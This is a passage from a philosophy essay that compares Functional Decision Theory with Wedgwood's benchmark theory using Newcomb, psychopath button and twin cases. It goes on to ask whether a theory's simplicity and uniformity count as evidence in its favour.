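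Defenders answer that theorists may not draw the arrows as they like. Their reason for treating predictors and lesions differently is general and doesn't refer to the desired verdict. It also makes clear how to treat a perfect simulation or an exact twin. So FDT passes the test in these cases, and comparing it with the switching agent would be unfair.

It does less well when the reason for drawing an arrow is unclear, as in the psychopath button case, where Levinstein and Soares acknowledge two models that can give different verdicts. Schwarz raises a related difficulty. Suppose FDT returns one act in one problem and another in a second. When an agent imagines a different output in the first problem, should she hold the output in the second fixed? If she doesn't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of choosing a different act in a different kind of problem. The equation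 doesn't specify which outputs to hold fixed, so the modeller has to decide.

We could check how much freedom modellers have by giving a new problem to several people who accept FDT, without telling them which verdict the problem's inventor wants. If they all draw the same graph, the theory has settled the case. If only half of them connect the decision function to psychopathy, their verdicts come from something FDT doesn't supply.

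### A repair from academic philosophy

Academic philosophers also often develop decision theories in response to counterexamples. Benchmark theory is a good comparison because Wedgwood (2011) gave a formula for it and openly said which cases had prompted it. In *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem*, he wanted to keep CDT's advice to take both boxes while avoiding its advice in Egan's psychopath button case, where CDT tells an agent to press the button if she is confident enough that she isn't a psychopath.

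The title comes from *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo wishes that he lived in better times, and the wizard Gandalf replies that we have to decide only what to do with the time we have. Wedgwood takes this to mean that an agent should compare her options within each way the world might be, ignoring whether that world is a pleasant one. He calls these ways the world might be, which the agent cannot influence, states of nature. For each state *s*, the benchmark *b(s)* is the average value of her options in that state. An act *a* then has the value

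> Σ P(s | a) · (U(a, s) − b(s))

The probabilities are the ones EDT uses, so they reflect what the agent would learn by choosing the act. But the differences in brackets are like CDT's, because they compare the act only with other acts in the same state.

With an infallible predictor in Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is $500 below the benchmark in both states and two-boxing is $500 above it, so the agent takes both boxes. In the psychopath button case, suppose pressing is worth −90 if the agent is a psychopath and 10 if she isn't, while not pressing is worth 0 either way. Every psychopath would press, and no one else would. If she presses, then, she is a psychopath and does 45 worse than the benchmark, whereas if she doesn't, she isn't one and does only 5 worse, so she doesn't press.

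Wedgwood also gives an argument that doesn't rely on dilemmas about buttons or boxes. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" might be true of you now, but it would stop being true if you believed it. He argues that when you decide whether to believe something, you should therefore ask how probable it would be if you believed it. By analogy, an agent deciding whether to perform an act should use probabilities assessed on the supposition that she has chosen it. Someone could accept this argument without having heard of Egan's case, so the theory does well on the first part of the test.

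The second part raises a serious problem, because agents nearly always have dreadful options that they never consider, such as giving all their money to the politician they most despise. Each of these lowers the benchmark in every state and can reverse the ranking of the sensible options. Wedgwood therefore excludes any option that the agent is virtually certain she won't choose, along with any dominated option, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. He denies that excluding dominated options is ad hoc, because such an option ranks below the alternative that dominates it wherever we place the benchmark.

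In *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, Schwarz argues that the exclusion hides a fault in the formula. In his example, you and your twin can each press a red button, a green button or neither, and you are confident that you will both do the same.

| Your choice | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
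| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The benchmarks in the three columns are $40, $30 and $100. If you and your twin choose alike, pressing red leaves you $35 below the benchmark, green $30 below and neither $40 below. The formula therefore recommends green, although pressing neither is certain to pay more. Wedgwood's exclusion removes green, but Schwarz asks why we may remove an option that the theory's own principles rank highest. Without green, red falls $27.50 below the new benchmark and pressing neither falls $70 below, so the theory recommends red. You will then almost certainly get $5 when you could have had $60. Wedgwood accepts a verdict of this kind in another example, though he reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagree.

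Schwarz also found a problem in a slight variant of the original case. If killing the psychopaths is worth 100 instead of 10 to an agent who isn't one, pressing still falls 45 below the benchmark, but not pressing now falls 50 below. According to benchmark theory, the agent should then press. Schwarz doesn't share Egan's intuition, but he points out that anyone who does has the same reason as before not to press, since pressing is virtually certain to kill the agent. This looks very much like overfitting, because the formula gives the verdict that prompted it but stops doing so when one payoff changes.

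Wedgwood's benchmark theory needed an exclusion rule within the paper that introduced it, while FDT has kept a single equation. But the comparison only partly favors FDT, because benchmark theory is easier to refute, which Popper would have counted in its favor. Schwarz refuted benchmark theory, in his own view, with a few lines of arithmetic, whereas FDT's defenders can often respond to a difficult case by reconsidering the graph used to model it.

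### Is uniformity evidence?

Yudkowsky and Soares count it in FDT's favour that a single rule handles so many problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists several senses in which a theory can be simple, including having fewer adjustable numbers, fewer extraneous assumptions and a more unified explanation. FDT does well on unity, but less well on adjustable parts if theorists must use their judgement to draw an arrow for every new problem.

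The argument from overfitting gives some reason to prefer a short, uniform rule, even if it conflicts with a few intuitions about particular cases. People judge the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes differently even though the payoffs match, so these intuitions contain something like measurement error, and a theory that fit all of them would probably fit some mistakes. But Akaike's result concerns how well a curve will predict more data of the same kind. Applied to decision theories, it could at most show which theory will best predict people's future intuitions, and that wouldn't matter to a two-boxer who thinks one-boxers are confused.

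Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity is ever evidence for a philosophical theory. Sober and Michael Huemer have each argued that the good reasons for preferring simple theories in science mostly don't carry over to philosophy. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, replies that they looked only at theories about what exists, such as theories of minds or numbers. Philosophers also try to state the norms behind a practice, as when they ask what counts as knowledge. When they find cases of justified true belief that aren't knowledge, they look for one further condition that covers all of them instead of a separate condition for each. Decision theory is similar, since it tries to state the norms behind good choices.

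Lange's main example of an argument from unity concerns beliefs that seem able to end a chain of demands for justification. Rudolf Carnap explained this power by convention for truths about meaning, and by evidence for obvious facts such as that there have been black dogs. W. V. Quine explained both cases by how many of our other beliefs depend on them. Lange thinks that having a single explanation counts in Quine's favour. Similarly, an FDT agent has one explanation for one-boxing and smoking, while an agent who switches theories needs two.

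But Carnap and Quine agreed that both kinds of belief had the power they were trying to explain. Decision theorists don't agree that one-boxing is rational, so a two-boxer sees nothing there for FDT to unify. She also has a uniform theory of her own, since CDT uses one rule for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, as does EDT. Lange's paper quotes a principle that favours, between two otherwise equally good theories, the one with a unified account of "what seem like unified phenomena". That principle can't settle whether these two problems are alike and deserve the same treatment, as Gibbard and Harper thought, or whether the predictor makes them different, as Yudkowsky and Soares think.

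Lange notes that simplicity doesn't always count in a theory's favour. In anthropology and sociology, he says, a very simple hypothesis may be implausible because we have good reason to expect many causes. Someone who thinks that an act's effects and its value as evidence both matter to rational choice could say the same about decision theory. Uniformity is still a good reason to reject a list of cases, and a reason to prefer FDT to a patchwork that gives the same verdicts. But it gives FDT no advantage over CDT or EDT, which also have one rule each, and whose followers disagree with FDT's followers about what the rule should achieve.
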